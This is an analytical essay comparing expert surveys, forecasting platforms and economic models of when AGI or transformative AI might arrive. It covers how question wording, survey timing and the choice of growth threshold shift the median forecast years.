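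HLMI should, if anything, come later than full automation. Jobs consist of tasks, and fitting those tasks together is also a task, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues also find it surprising that full automation gets the later date, as it now has in three surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the 352 researchers surveyed in 2016 put full automation 122 years away.

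| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLMI, 10 percent chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50 percent chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour, 10 percent chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Full automation of labour, 50 percent chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap at 50 percent | 77 years | 104 years | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences between the questions besides the definitions. One is that only the HLMI question told researchers to assume that science continues without major disruption. This could explain a later date for full automation, but researchers would have to be very pessimistic for it to explain a 69-year gap. Suppose they would give full automation an 80 percent chance by 2116 if nothing disrupted science. To lower that to 50 percent, they would have to believe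 there was a 37.5 percent chance of a disruption that prevented full automation through 2116.

The two versions also differed in what came before the question. Researchers who got the full-automation version first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They were then asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for automating all jobs. The occupations they named were most often in computing and mathematics, ahead of science, healthcare and management, so many respondents may have been thinking of work like their own.

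In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) mention two more possibilities, based on testing the questions. Respondents may picture physical work when they think of an occupation but not when they think of a task. They may also have assumed that full automation requires adoption, despite the instruction. So RAND misreads the question, but some respondents may have misread it the same way, and it's impossible to tell from the data how many did.

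The researchers' other forecasts contain similar contradictions. They expected machines to be able to do every task by 2047, but to replace surgeons and AI researchers only after 2050. They also expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 2050, three years after their date for machines doing every task. Different people answered these questions, so individuals weren't necessarily inconsistent. But random groups from the same population shouldn't differ like this if they have settled views about what they are predicting.

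Most of the 69-year gap is probably a *framing effect*, a difference in answers caused by how a question is asked. Another result suggests that the HLMI date is closer to the progress researchers were seeing in their own work. AI Impacts asked researchers how far their area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they entered it, then extended that progress in a straight line. If an area had covered a quarter of the distance in five years, the whole distance would take 20. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for full automation.

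### Asking for a year or for a probability

In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts also varied the form of the answer. Half the researchers who got the HLMI question gave the number of years until HLMI would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of existing. The other half gave the probability that it would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years.

Researchers asked to name years gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) an even chance within 17 years, or by 2040, while those asked to name probabilities reached an even chance only after 34 years, in 2057. A consistent forecaster would describe the same probability curve under either wording. For example, someone who gives HLMI an even chance within 17 years should put its chance within 20 years at 50 percent or more. The well-known figure of 2047 combines the answers to both wordings.

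This framing effect is easier to establish than the gap between tasks and occupations, because both halves of the respondents were given the same definition. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing shifts forecasts by 10 to 15 years within one definition, which is slightly low for this case. The effect also appeared in 2016 and 2022, in the same direction. Nobody has shown why it happens. Perhaps a researcher who reads "40 years" in the question takes it as a hint that such things take decades. It is also unknown which form of the question gives more accurate forecasts, so Grace and colleagues weight the two equally.

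The calculation behind the median year matters too. Each researcher gives three points, a year and a probability for each, and Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to them. They then average the curves. If *F*₁(*t*) is the probability that the first researcher gives to HLMI by year *t*, and there are *n* researchers, the combined probability is

*F*(*t*) = (*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)) / *n*

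and the median year is the one in which *F*(*t*) reaches 50 percent. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement.

Averaging gives a lot of influence to people who expect the event very late or never. In the 2023 survey, "never" counted as 100 million years. Suppose three researchers in ten say that full automation will never happen. The combined curve reaches 50 percent only when the other seven are, on average, more than 71 percent sure it has happened. If those seven all have median years in the 2050s, so does the median researcher, but the combined median could be decades later.

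A similar effect may have widened the gap between HLMI and full automation. In 2023, the two thresholds were only ten years apart at the 10 percent level, where the researchers with the earliest dates have the most influence. Those researchers seem to have treated the two questions as roughly the same, and most of the difference comes from people who expected full automation to take a very long time.

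### A survey from 2023

These dates are now mainly of historical interest. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, which included the release of ChatGPT, the median for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the median for full automation moved 48 years earlier. AI has had three more years of progress since then. Two of the 2023 forecasts already look much too late. The researchers thought AI would take 22 years to prove theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals and 19 years to research and write a high-quality paper on machine learning.

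AI Impacts ran another round in 2024. Grace wrote in *FAQ* (October 2025) that the results were "coming soon", but AI Impacts doesn't seem to have published them. They would also be two years old by now.

Grace's defense of the method is mostly persuasive. AI Impacts wrote to every author it could find at the six venues, kept the topic vague in the invitation and paid respondents $50. Fifteen percent took part, which is normal for a survey of this size. People who did their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest and were a little less likely to respond, so a more representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date.

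A better sample wouldn't remove the framing effects. Only 7.6 percent of the researchers said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. Most were experts in building AI who had to forecast on the spot, and people without a settled opinion are probably the most sensitive to wording.

Even the label HLMI has changed its meaning. In a survey about AI progress in 2025, forecasters gave a median date of 2030 for "human-level machine intelligence", also abbreviated HLMI. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, this meant AI that is better than humans at every *cognitive* task. That definition leaves out physical work, and the people who chose to answer were probably much more interested in AI forecasting than the average conference-paper author. The 17-year gap between "HLMI by 2030" and "HLMI by 2047" doesn't show that experts changed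 their forecasts, because the two dates come from different groups forecasting different events.

### LEAP's definition and its median year

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a newer source, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. It asked about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

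The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every primarily non-physical occupation, across all sectors, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks that such a person performs. The standard is human performance in 2025.
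- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

This work-based definition specifies most of what OpenAI's Charter leaves open: the comparison group, the share of tasks, the base year and the price. It is also demanding, because the 90 percent threshold applies to each occupation separately. A system that could do all the work of accountants, lawyers and programmers would not qualify if it could do only 85 percent of air traffic controllers' tasks.

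LEAP's price condition is much looser than HLMI's, which requires machines to be cheaper than human workers. If an accountant costs an employer $50 an hour, a system that costs $250 for the same work still qualifies. Few firms would replace the accountant at that price, so AGI as LEAP defines it could exist for some time with little effect on employment.

The panel forecast the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists would *agree* before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year this would happen if it did. It didn't directly forecast when such a system would exist. Agreement is easier to observe than AGI, but it may come later. Experts can disagree about a label for a long time, as the argument over GPT-6 Astra shows, although LEAP's definition is precise enough to shorten that argument.

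The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that the panel would agree before 2100. Assuming it would, the median forecast year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

The year 2050 is conditional, because it leaves out the 20 percent chance that the panel won't agree this century. If *F*(*t*) is the conditional curve, the overall probability by year *t* is

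P(agreement by *t*) = 0.8 × *F*(*t*)

This reaches 50 percent when *F*(*t*) is 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5 percent. The conditional curve is at 50 percent in 2050 and 75 percent in 2065. Since 62.5 percent is halfway between those values, linear interpolation gives a median year of about 2057, seven years later than the headline figure.

The conversion is rough because the 80 percent and 2050 figures are separate medians across the panel, and the median expert may differ between the two questions. The institute's summary doesn't give quartiles for the superforecasters, but if their curve has a similar shape, their overall median is around 2054.

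LEAP's median of 2057 is ten years later than the AI Impacts survey's median for HLMI. This is surprising because LEAP's definition is easier to meet in several ways: it leaves out physical work, allows the system to fail at a tenth of the tasks and lets it cost five times as much as a person. The panel also answered two and a half years later, after a great deal of progress. The 90th-percentile standard and the need for agreement would make the forecast later, but they don't seem strong enough to explain the gap. LEAP's experts may be more cautious than the researchers of 2023, or may have thought harder about a more detailed question. The mention of 2100 may also have led them to think of a distant date, much as fixed years did for respondents to the AI Impacts survey.

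Experts in the same LEAP survey also forecast AI's effect on society, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity, level 9 is the technology of a millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. For 2040, the experts gave an average probability of 24 percent to level 9 and 11 percent to level 10. Together, these give a 35 percent chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by then, a threshold close to the usual meaning of transformative AI.

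By the same interpolation, the experts give only about a 22 percent chance that the panel will agree by 2040 that AGI exists. They seem to think AI could transform society before it meets LEAP's definition of AGI, or at least before the panel agrees that it has. The comparison mixes averages with medians, and a few very high estimates can pull up an average. Even so, a work-based threshold may not always come before a large effect on society, because a system that failed in a handful of occupations could still change most of the others.

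### LEAP's forecasts of time horizons

LEAP also asked about METR's time horizon, so some of its forecasts can already be checked. The median expert expected AI to succeed at eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time by 2030. Superforecasters said 2028, and the public said 2037.

When the survey opened, the longest 80 percent time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so one model had already covered most of the progress the panel expected by December.

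The 80 percent horizon would have reached eight hours in about October 2026 if it had continued from there at its recent pace, doubling every 3.6 months. This date is an extrapolation, and METR's estimates have wide margins of error. If it is roughly right, AI crossed the threshold more than a year before the superforecasters' median year and more than three years before the experts'.

This doesn't prove that 2057 is too late for AGI, because LEAP defines AGI as able to do every desk job, and software is where AI has improved fastest. A forecaster could have underestimated progress on software and been right about everything else. But the panelists would have known about the recent pace of software progress when they answered the AGI question, and many would probably give earlier dates today.

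### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast the answers to thousands of questions. Two of its questions about AGI have each attracted close to 2,000 forecasters. Both define AGI by a set of tests and don't mention jobs, costs or profit.

The easier question is about the first "weakly general" AI system. To qualify, a single system has to pass a text-based Turing test, in which judges try to tell it apart from a person, and a test of whether it can work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to. It also has to do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and learn the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from limited practice.

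The harder question, about the first "general" system, requires the system to pass a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, while the judges try to expose it as a machine. It must also answer exam questions in dozens of subjects, solve programming problems and, given a suitable robot body, assemble a complicated model car from instructions.

In mid-2026 the median date on Metaculus was 3 September 2027 for the weakly general system and 8 November 2030 for the general one. Both dates were very uncertain, with the middle half of the probability running from September 2026 to November 2029 for the weakly general system and from March 2028 to October 2036 for the general one.

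The harder Metaculus threshold includes a physical task and LEAP's definition does not, yet the Metaculus median is about 27 years earlier. Building one model car with a robot is a much smaller achievement than beating leading professionals in every non-physical occupation. Once a developer has a system that can probably pass, the Metaculus tests could take a few weeks. Checking every non-physical occupation would be a very large project, and the evidence might be incomplete for years.

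The Metaculus questions add a different delay, because both ask when somebody will have "devised, tested, and publicly announced" the system. A company could have a model able to pass all the tests but see no commercial reason to run them, especially the older ones. The date would then depend on when someone chose to test the model rather than on what AI could do.

Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts of this kind have shortened from about 50 years to about five. But Metaculus's dates moved only slightly later between early 2025 and mid-2026. The forecast for the first weakly general system went from December 2026 to September 2027, and the one for the first general system, a question that opened in 2020, went from April to November 2030. The forecast wait for both still shortened, because the dates slipped by less time than had passed, though someone looking only at the median years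 would think the forecasters had become slightly more pessimistic.

### Three forecasters and one threshold

Forecasters can give very different dates for AGI even when they answer the same question, which suggests that wording doesn't explain most of their disagreement. In a November 2023 discussion on the forum LessWrong, Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who had each spent a long time on AI forecasting, gave median estimates of when AI would be able to do 99 percent of the jobs that people were then doing fully remotely. Kokotajlo said four years (2027), Cotra said 13 (2036) and Erdil said 40 (2063).

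The threshold was the ability to do a fixed list of jobs, so the three couldn't be disagreeing about adoption. They also knew one another's arguments, yet their earliest and latest dates were 36 years apart, a larger gap than the one between Metaculus and LEAP in 2026. Three people are a tiny sample, and their disagreement made the discussion more interesting, so it may exaggerate how much experts differ in general. But it shows that a clear definition isn't enough to produce agreement.

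All three have since forecast other thresholds. Kokotajlo now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, though Lifland and colleagues report that in August he gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. His expectations for the late 2020s have therefore changed little since 2023, but a superhuman AI researcher isn't the same as a system that can do 99 percent of remote jobs.

Cotra's views seem to have changed more. In January 2026 she gave roughly the same date for a self-sufficient AI population as she had given in 2023 for remote jobs. A self-sufficient population is a much harder threshold, so her date for remote jobs has presumably moved several years earlier.

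Erdil has moved the most. He later co-founded the company Mechanize and, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, publicly argued for timelines of several decades. But in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. Full automation sounds at least as demanding as automating 99 percent of remote jobs, yet his median is 23 years earlier than his date from 2023.

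The three forecasters seem to have moved closer together, though their forecasts no longer answer the same question. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tried to put the forecasts of 15 people and organisations, including these three, on one scale, the date when machines could do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. FutureSearch admits that it is "a bit of a stretch" to say that some of the forecasters use this definition.

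Most of the group moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. Several, including Kokotajlo and the Metaculus community, then moved them later during 2025, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier. They were reacting to much the same news, so their agreement isn't independent evidence that they were right.

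Past accuracy doesn't yet show whose timeline is right. Epoch AI compared predictions about AI in 2025 from people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later. The people with longer timelines were slightly more accurate, but the difference was small enough to be chance. One reason the groups did about equally well is that forecasters can agree about next year's test scores and disagree about what those scores will lead to.

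### The forecasts side by side

| Threshold | Who answered | When | Median year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply | 461 AI researchers | Summer 2022 | 2060 |
| The same | 1,714 AI researchers | October 2023 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour: every occupation, better and more cheaply | 774 AI researchers | October 2023 | 2116 |
| Every cognitive task | Participants in a survey about AI in 2025 | For 2025 | 2030 |
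| 99 percent of fully remote jobs | Kokotajlo | November 2023 | 2027 |
| The same | Cotra | November 2023 | 2036 |
| The same | Erdil | November 2023 | 2063 |
| Weakly general AI: a set of tests | About 1,800 Metaculus forecasters | Mid-2026 | 2027 |
| General AI: harder tests, including robotics | About 1,900 Metaculus forecasters | Mid-2026 | 2030 |
| LEAP's AGI: 90 percent of tasks in every desk job | LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | About 2057 (2050 if before 2100) |
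| The same | LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | About 2054 (2047 if before 2100) |

The forecast years range from 2027 to 2116, but few pairs of rows differ in only one respect. The 2023 rows for HLMI and full automation come closest to isolating the effect of wording, since AI Impacts drew both groups at random from the same population in the same month. The wording and the preceding questions together made a difference of 69 years. The two HLMI rows come closest to isolating the effect of the survey date, and their forecasts differ by 13 years although the surveys were only a little over a year apart. The rows for Kokotajlo and Erdil isolate the effect of the forecaster, and differ by 36 years.

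These three numbers show that wording, timing and the choice of forecaster can each move a median year by more than a decade. They can't be added up or turned into shares of the total disagreement. The 69 years come from an unusually sensitive question, and the 36 years from people who had been invited to disagree.

Most comparisons in the news mix all three. Metaculus's 2030 and LEAP's 2057 differ both in the threshold and in who answered. People on Metaculus choose which questions to forecast, and those who choose AGI are probably more interested in it, and perhaps more convinced that it's near, than the economists and policy researchers on LEAP's panel. LEAP's superforecasters used the same definition as its experts, and their forecast was within three years of the experts' forecast. That suggests the threshold explains much of the gap between Metaculus and LEAP. The simplest test would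 be to ask Metaculus forecasters the question with LEAP's definition, but nobody seems to have done this.

When a question is asked also matters more than it used to. LEAP's panel answered in the spring, before METR's estimate of faster AI research led Kokotajlo and others to move their forecasts earlier. If LEAP asked the same panel the same question now and got a median of 2050 instead of 2057, the news of the past six months could easily explain the change.

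## Thresholds set by economic growth

AI could cross most of the thresholds in those surveys before the economy grew any faster. Some definitions use economic growth itself as the threshold, which statistical offices already measure and no AI company controls. But growth depends on how much work AI takes over, how quickly, and how much the remaining work limits output. Two people who agree about AI's abilities can therefore expect very different growth.

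### Transformative AI and the tenfold rise

Holden Karnofsky introduced the term *transformative AI* at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, defining it roughly as AI that drives a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this left much to judgement, Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, added a more detailed definition that AI can meet in any of three ways. It could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives a transition on that scale. It could drive the transition itself, for example as surveillance or autonomous weapons. Or it could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs, or more than half of world wages, in 2016, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers.

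The last of these defines transformative AI by the work it can do, measured against a base year, although most people take the term to describe an outcome. Even the rough version doesn't require the outcome to have happened by the forecast date. Open Philanthropy explained in a later note that it meant the date by which the impact would be more or less "locked in". It pointed out that the eventual effects of the industrial revolution may have been guaranteed by 1810, though most came later. Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years, by 2036. His later *Forecasting Transformative AI*, on Cold Takes, concentrated on AI that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.

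Ajeya Cotra quantified the idea in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. World growth rose about tenfold over the industrial revolution, from around 0.1 percent a year before 1700 to around 1 percent after 1850. The world economy now grows by 2 to 3 percent a year, so another tenfold rise would bring growth to 20 to 30 percent a year. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Cotra started from an economy that doubles every 25 years, which would double every two and a half years at ten times the speed.

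Cotra's definitions of transformative AI differ on whether faster growth has to occur. On AXRP, transformative AI "makes growth go 10x faster", but in Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence* it only has to be "capable of causing" the acceleration. The 2020 version, which Kokotajlo quotes in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), assumes that people use the AI everywhere it would be profitable. A system could therefore qualify even if its owner kept it off the market and the growth never happened, though outsiders would need a model of the economy to tell. The reported profit threshold in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft is also about what a system is able to do, although both definitions sound as if they require actual results.

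Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposed a threshold that would have to show up in economic statistics. In a February 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he dismissed companies' own declarations of AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said the real benchmark was the world growing at 10 percent. He was loose about the number, also mentioning 7 percent, and 5 percent for the developed world after inflation. China grew about 10 percent a year for three decades while it caught up with richer countries, but the world as a whole has never come close to that rate.

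### Cost savings in a small part of the economy

To work out what either threshold demands of AI, economists start from tasks. Their simplest rule is Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten. In the form that matters here,

gain in productivity ≈ share of the economy affected × average cost saving

If bookkeeping accounts for 2 percent of an economy's costs and AI makes it 10 percent cheaper, the economy can produce about 0.2 percent more with the same resources.

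Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, applied this rule to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He took an estimate that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks by value, and assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of the economy. An average cost saving of about 14 percent on that share gives a gain of about 0.7 percent over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

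The rule is less controversial than the numbers that go into it. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and estimated 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his figure. Acemoglu's savings came from experiments with early chatbots, so they are weak evidence about agents that finish a week's work alone. Still, even at the larger estimate, growth would rise from 3 percent to less than 4.

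Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small changes. If AI makes a large part of the economy's work almost free, prices change, people change jobs, and estimates based on the old shares are no longer accurate.

### Half the tasks made free

For larger changes, the result depends on how well more of one task can make up for less of another, which economists measure with the *elasticity of substitution*. At zero, tasks are useful only in fixed proportions. Below one, every task is essential, so unlimited amounts of some tasks still produce only a finite output. For example, a restaurant with unlimited sauce still needs somebody to cook the fish. At one or above, enough of one task can make up for any shortage of another.

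An elasticity of 0.5 makes the arithmetic easy. Suppose an economy has many equally important tasks, all done by people, and call the amount done of each task *x*. With this elasticity, total output *Y* follows from

1/*Y* = the average of 1/*x* over all tasks

At the start every *x* is 1, so *Y* is 1. AI then takes over a share *s* of the tasks and does unlimited amounts of them for nothing, so for those tasks 1/*x* falls to zero. If the displaced workers stay in their old tasks, where they no longer add anything, the other tasks continue exactly as before. They make up 1 − *s* of the total, so 1/*Y* is 1 − *s* and

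*Y* = 1 / (1 − *s*)

Now suppose the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks and do them as well as the people already there. Each remaining task gets 1/(1 − *s*) times as much labour, so its 1/*x* is 1 − *s* instead of 1. The average becomes (1 − *s*) × (1 − *s*), and

*Y* = 1 / (1 − *s*)²

If AI takes over half the tasks, output doubles in the first case and quadruples in the second. The AI is identical in both.

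Other elasticities change the exponents. Jones and Tonetti's equations give σ/(1 − σ) when workers stay and 1/(1 − σ) when they move, where σ is the elasticity. The table shows output as a multiple of its starting level:

| Elasticity | Half the tasks free, workers stay | Half free, workers move | 90 percent free, workers stay | 90 percent free, workers move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 27 |
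| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.67 | 4 | 8 | 100 | 1,000 |

Elasticities are hard to measure, and using 0.67 instead of 0.3 changes the result from a gain of about a third to a fourfold rise, even if nobody changes jobs.

In one of Jones and Tonetti's examples, infinitely productive machines take over all cognitive work, which the two economists put at a third of GDP. Output rises by only 18 percent with their preferred elasticity of 0.3, and by half with an elasticity of 0.5. They hold everything else constant, so the displaced office workers add nothing. If those workers instead doubled the workforce for manual tasks, output would double with an elasticity of 0.5. The formula for workers who move gives a slightly larger increase, to 2.25 times, but this is too high because a third of the economy's income goes to buildings and machines, which office workers can't replace.

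### How quickly the gain arrives

All these figures are one-off gains, so converting them to annual growth rates depends on how many years the gains take. A fourfold rise is about 7 percent a year over 20 years and 3.5 percent over 40. A twofold rise is about 3.5 percent a year over 20 years and 1.7 percent over 40.

Leaving aside growth from other sources, a fourfold gain would have to arrive in less than 15 years to reach Nadella's 10 percent annual growth, and in less than eight to reach the lower end of Cotra's range. Once AI does half the tasks and workers have moved into the other half, growth falls back unless AI keeps taking over more tasks. A forecast of 10 percent growth should therefore specify whether a single year at that rate is enough.

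AI that passed Karnofsky's test of half of world wages might add less than 2 percent a year to growth or more than 20 percent, depending on whether workers move and how long the change takes. Karnofsky thought that AI meeting the detailed definition would "quite likely" meet the rough one too. This is most plausible if adoption is quick, or if AI able to do half of all work soon becomes able to do the rest. Karnofsky seems to have had the second case partly in mind.

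### Weak links

Economists who expect modest growth often call the tasks that AI can't yet do "weak links". Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), which summarises an article by Charles Jones, gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal failed. Jones also notes that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times more productive. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones considers it distinctly possible that AI will speed up American growth, which has stayed near 2 percent for 150 years, but he expects weak links to slow the acceleration.

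Jones and Tonetti base their elasticity of 0.3 on studies of how easily machines replace labour in general, which find values from about 0.3 to 0.7. Those studies also count labour that firms replace by automating more tasks, so the elasticity between tasks should be lower. Computers' share of income in the American private economy rose to about 4.3 percent around 2000 and has since fallen to 3 percent, despite the enormous growth in computing power. This also suggests a low elasticity, because when something becomes abundant and its share of income falls, other things are probably holding output back.

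The two economists then simulate future growth at two rates of machine improvement. If machines keep improving relative to people as they have in the private economy since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030, and income in the model becomes infinite around 2060, which means the model no longer applies. Growth in the faster simulation starts at 4.2 percent, about twice the actual rate.

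In the slower simulation, GDP looks the same for 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or people permanently keep 3 percent of them. Growth explodes in the first case and dwindles in the second, but not until the next century. GDP could therefore give little indication for decades of whether the economy is heading toward full automation.

The historical part of this work relies on a weak measurement. Jones and Tonetti estimated how many tasks machines had taken over in each period by querying ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, an approach they call a "heroic measurement". Using those numbers, they estimate that machines in the private economy improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If the true pace of automation was half the tool's figure, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

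In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor objects that the model assumes a fixed set of tasks and extrapolates from a century in which the last tasks were always slow to automate. The fast simulation reaches 13 percent growth by 2040, but Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent because more general AI would automate the difficult tasks earlier. Coey argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) that disagreement about weak links largely explains why economists and AI optimists expect such different growth.

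The objection mostly doesn't affect the elasticity. There is fairly good evidence that if some tasks remain unautomated, they will hold output back. But a century of data on looms, tractors and spreadsheets is weak evidence about how long any tasks will remain unautomated once a single system can learn most of them.

### Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy estimates how quickly AI might become able to automate cognitive tasks. It defines AGI as AI that could "readily" perform essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to make the necessary changes and could make them within a year. The report defines *takeoff* as the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them.

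Davidson considered measuring takeoff by economic growth, as the number of years annual growth takes to rise from 5 percent to 30 percent. Growth would be easier to observe, but Davidson chose to measure AI's abilities because they might increase explosively while GDP lagged far behind.

Davidson's best guess is that training AI to do every cognitive task takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI to do a fifth of them, though anything from ten times to 100 million times seemed plausible. (Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more and better chips.) In the model, rising human investment alone would provide that increase in about 12 years. But AI also speeds up the design of chips and algorithms and makes the economy richer, which pays for larger training runs. These effects cut the time to about five years. Across 10,000 simulations with varied assumptions,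 the median was about three years, and the middle 80 percent ran from ten months to twelve and a half years.

The simulations also give a path for world output. The growth rates here follow from the median doubling times that Davidson reports:

| Time before AI could automate all cognitive tasks | World output doubles in | Equivalent yearly growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | 21.1 years | 3 percent |
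| 5 years | 8.4 years | 9 percent |
| 2 years | 2.4 years | 33 percent |
| 1 year | 0.7 years | 170 percent |

In this model, the world passes Nadella's threshold more than two years before AGI, and Cotra's as well. People usually assume AGI will come first and the growth later. The model reverses this order because it assumes AI is put to work as soon as it is good enough. Davidson says this assumption makes the growth rates too high, and expects AI's impact to trail its abilities in most circumstances. A delay of several years between ability and use would put AGI first.

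Davidson is also more optimistic than Jones and Tonetti about weak links. He estimates that automating half of all tasks would raise output two- to eightfold. The eightfold rise matches the table's result for an elasticity of about 0.67 when workers move to the tasks that aren't automated. The twofold rise also assumes that workers move, but that AI does only as much of its tasks as people do of theirs.

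### When machines do everything growth needs

Restrepo starts with the economy at the end of the transition and divides work into two kinds. *Bottleneck* work must expand, or become more valuable without limit, for the economy to keep growing. Likely examples are producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. *Supplementary* work, perhaps including hospitality, crafts and literature, can stay at a fixed level while everything else grows.

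Computing power grows without limit in this model, and AGI provides a method for turning it into any kind of work. Suppose people alone continued to do some bottleneck task. The economy would have more and more of everything else and the same amount of that task, so the value of an extra unit would climb until it paid to use computers. Eventually, then, computers do at least part of every bottleneck task. If all work is of this kind, output becomes

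*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *H*)

where *Q* is the economy's computing power, *H* is the computing power it would take to reproduce what people do, and *A* is the output from one unit of computing. Before AGI, people and machines multiply each other's output. Now they simply add up, and since *H* is fixed while *Q* grows, output ends up growing at the same rate as *Q*. (Supplementary work that stays with people adds a further amount, but it is too limited to change the long-run rate.)

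Whether AGI brings 5 percent growth or 30 percent therefore depends on how fast the world can add computing power. If computers also do the research, growth is faster by a factor of 1 + 1/β, where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 2 and computing power grows by 20 percent a year, the economy grows by 30 percent a year.

Restrepo's figures also suggest that growth could come long after AGI. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain's at between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would then have between 8,000 and 8 million times the capacity of all computers. If the world's computing power doubled every year, it would take between 13 and 23 years to catch up, and until *Q* is comparable with *H*, even very fast growth in *Q* adds little to the total. The wait may be shorter, because the capacity estimate dates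 from 2023, so a few of those doublings have already happened, and many jobs may need far less computing than a whole brain. But AGI in Restrepo's sense exists as soon as the methods do, while a growth threshold would not be met until enough chips had been built.

If computing power is scarce, machines take over tasks gradually and wages change smoothly. If computing power is plentiful but methods for automating tasks are scarce, each breakthrough automates its task at once, and the wages of the people who did it can drop suddenly. In the long run, workers as a group earn at least as much as before AGI, as long as computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources.

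### The case for explosive growth

In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examine whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times faster. They start from ordinary growth theory, in which doubling both workers and machines roughly doubles output. An economy can build more machines by saving, but it can't add workers in the same way. If AI can do the workers' jobs, the economy can add labor by buying chips, and the extra output can be spent on more chips.

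A larger AI workforce would also do more research, which would give each worker better technology. Doubling every input would then more than double output, and each doubling of the economy could take less time than the one before. The speed of growth depends on how soon an AI worker earns enough to buy the hardware for another. If that hardware costs as much as an AI worker earns in a year, and owners reinvest half of those earnings, the AI workforce grows by 50 percent a year. Rapid automation would add a one-off jump of the kind in the formulas above.

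Erdil and Besiroglu review nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive growth. For example, governments might regulate AI heavily, or energy, land or raw materials might run short. Some tasks might resist automation, or companies might not trust AI systems enough to deploy them. They find most of the objections unlikely to be decisive and consider explosive growth plausible, but they don't think anyone should be highly confident of it. They are least sure about how strictly governments will regulate AI, how much physical bottlenecks will limit growth and how fast automation could happen.

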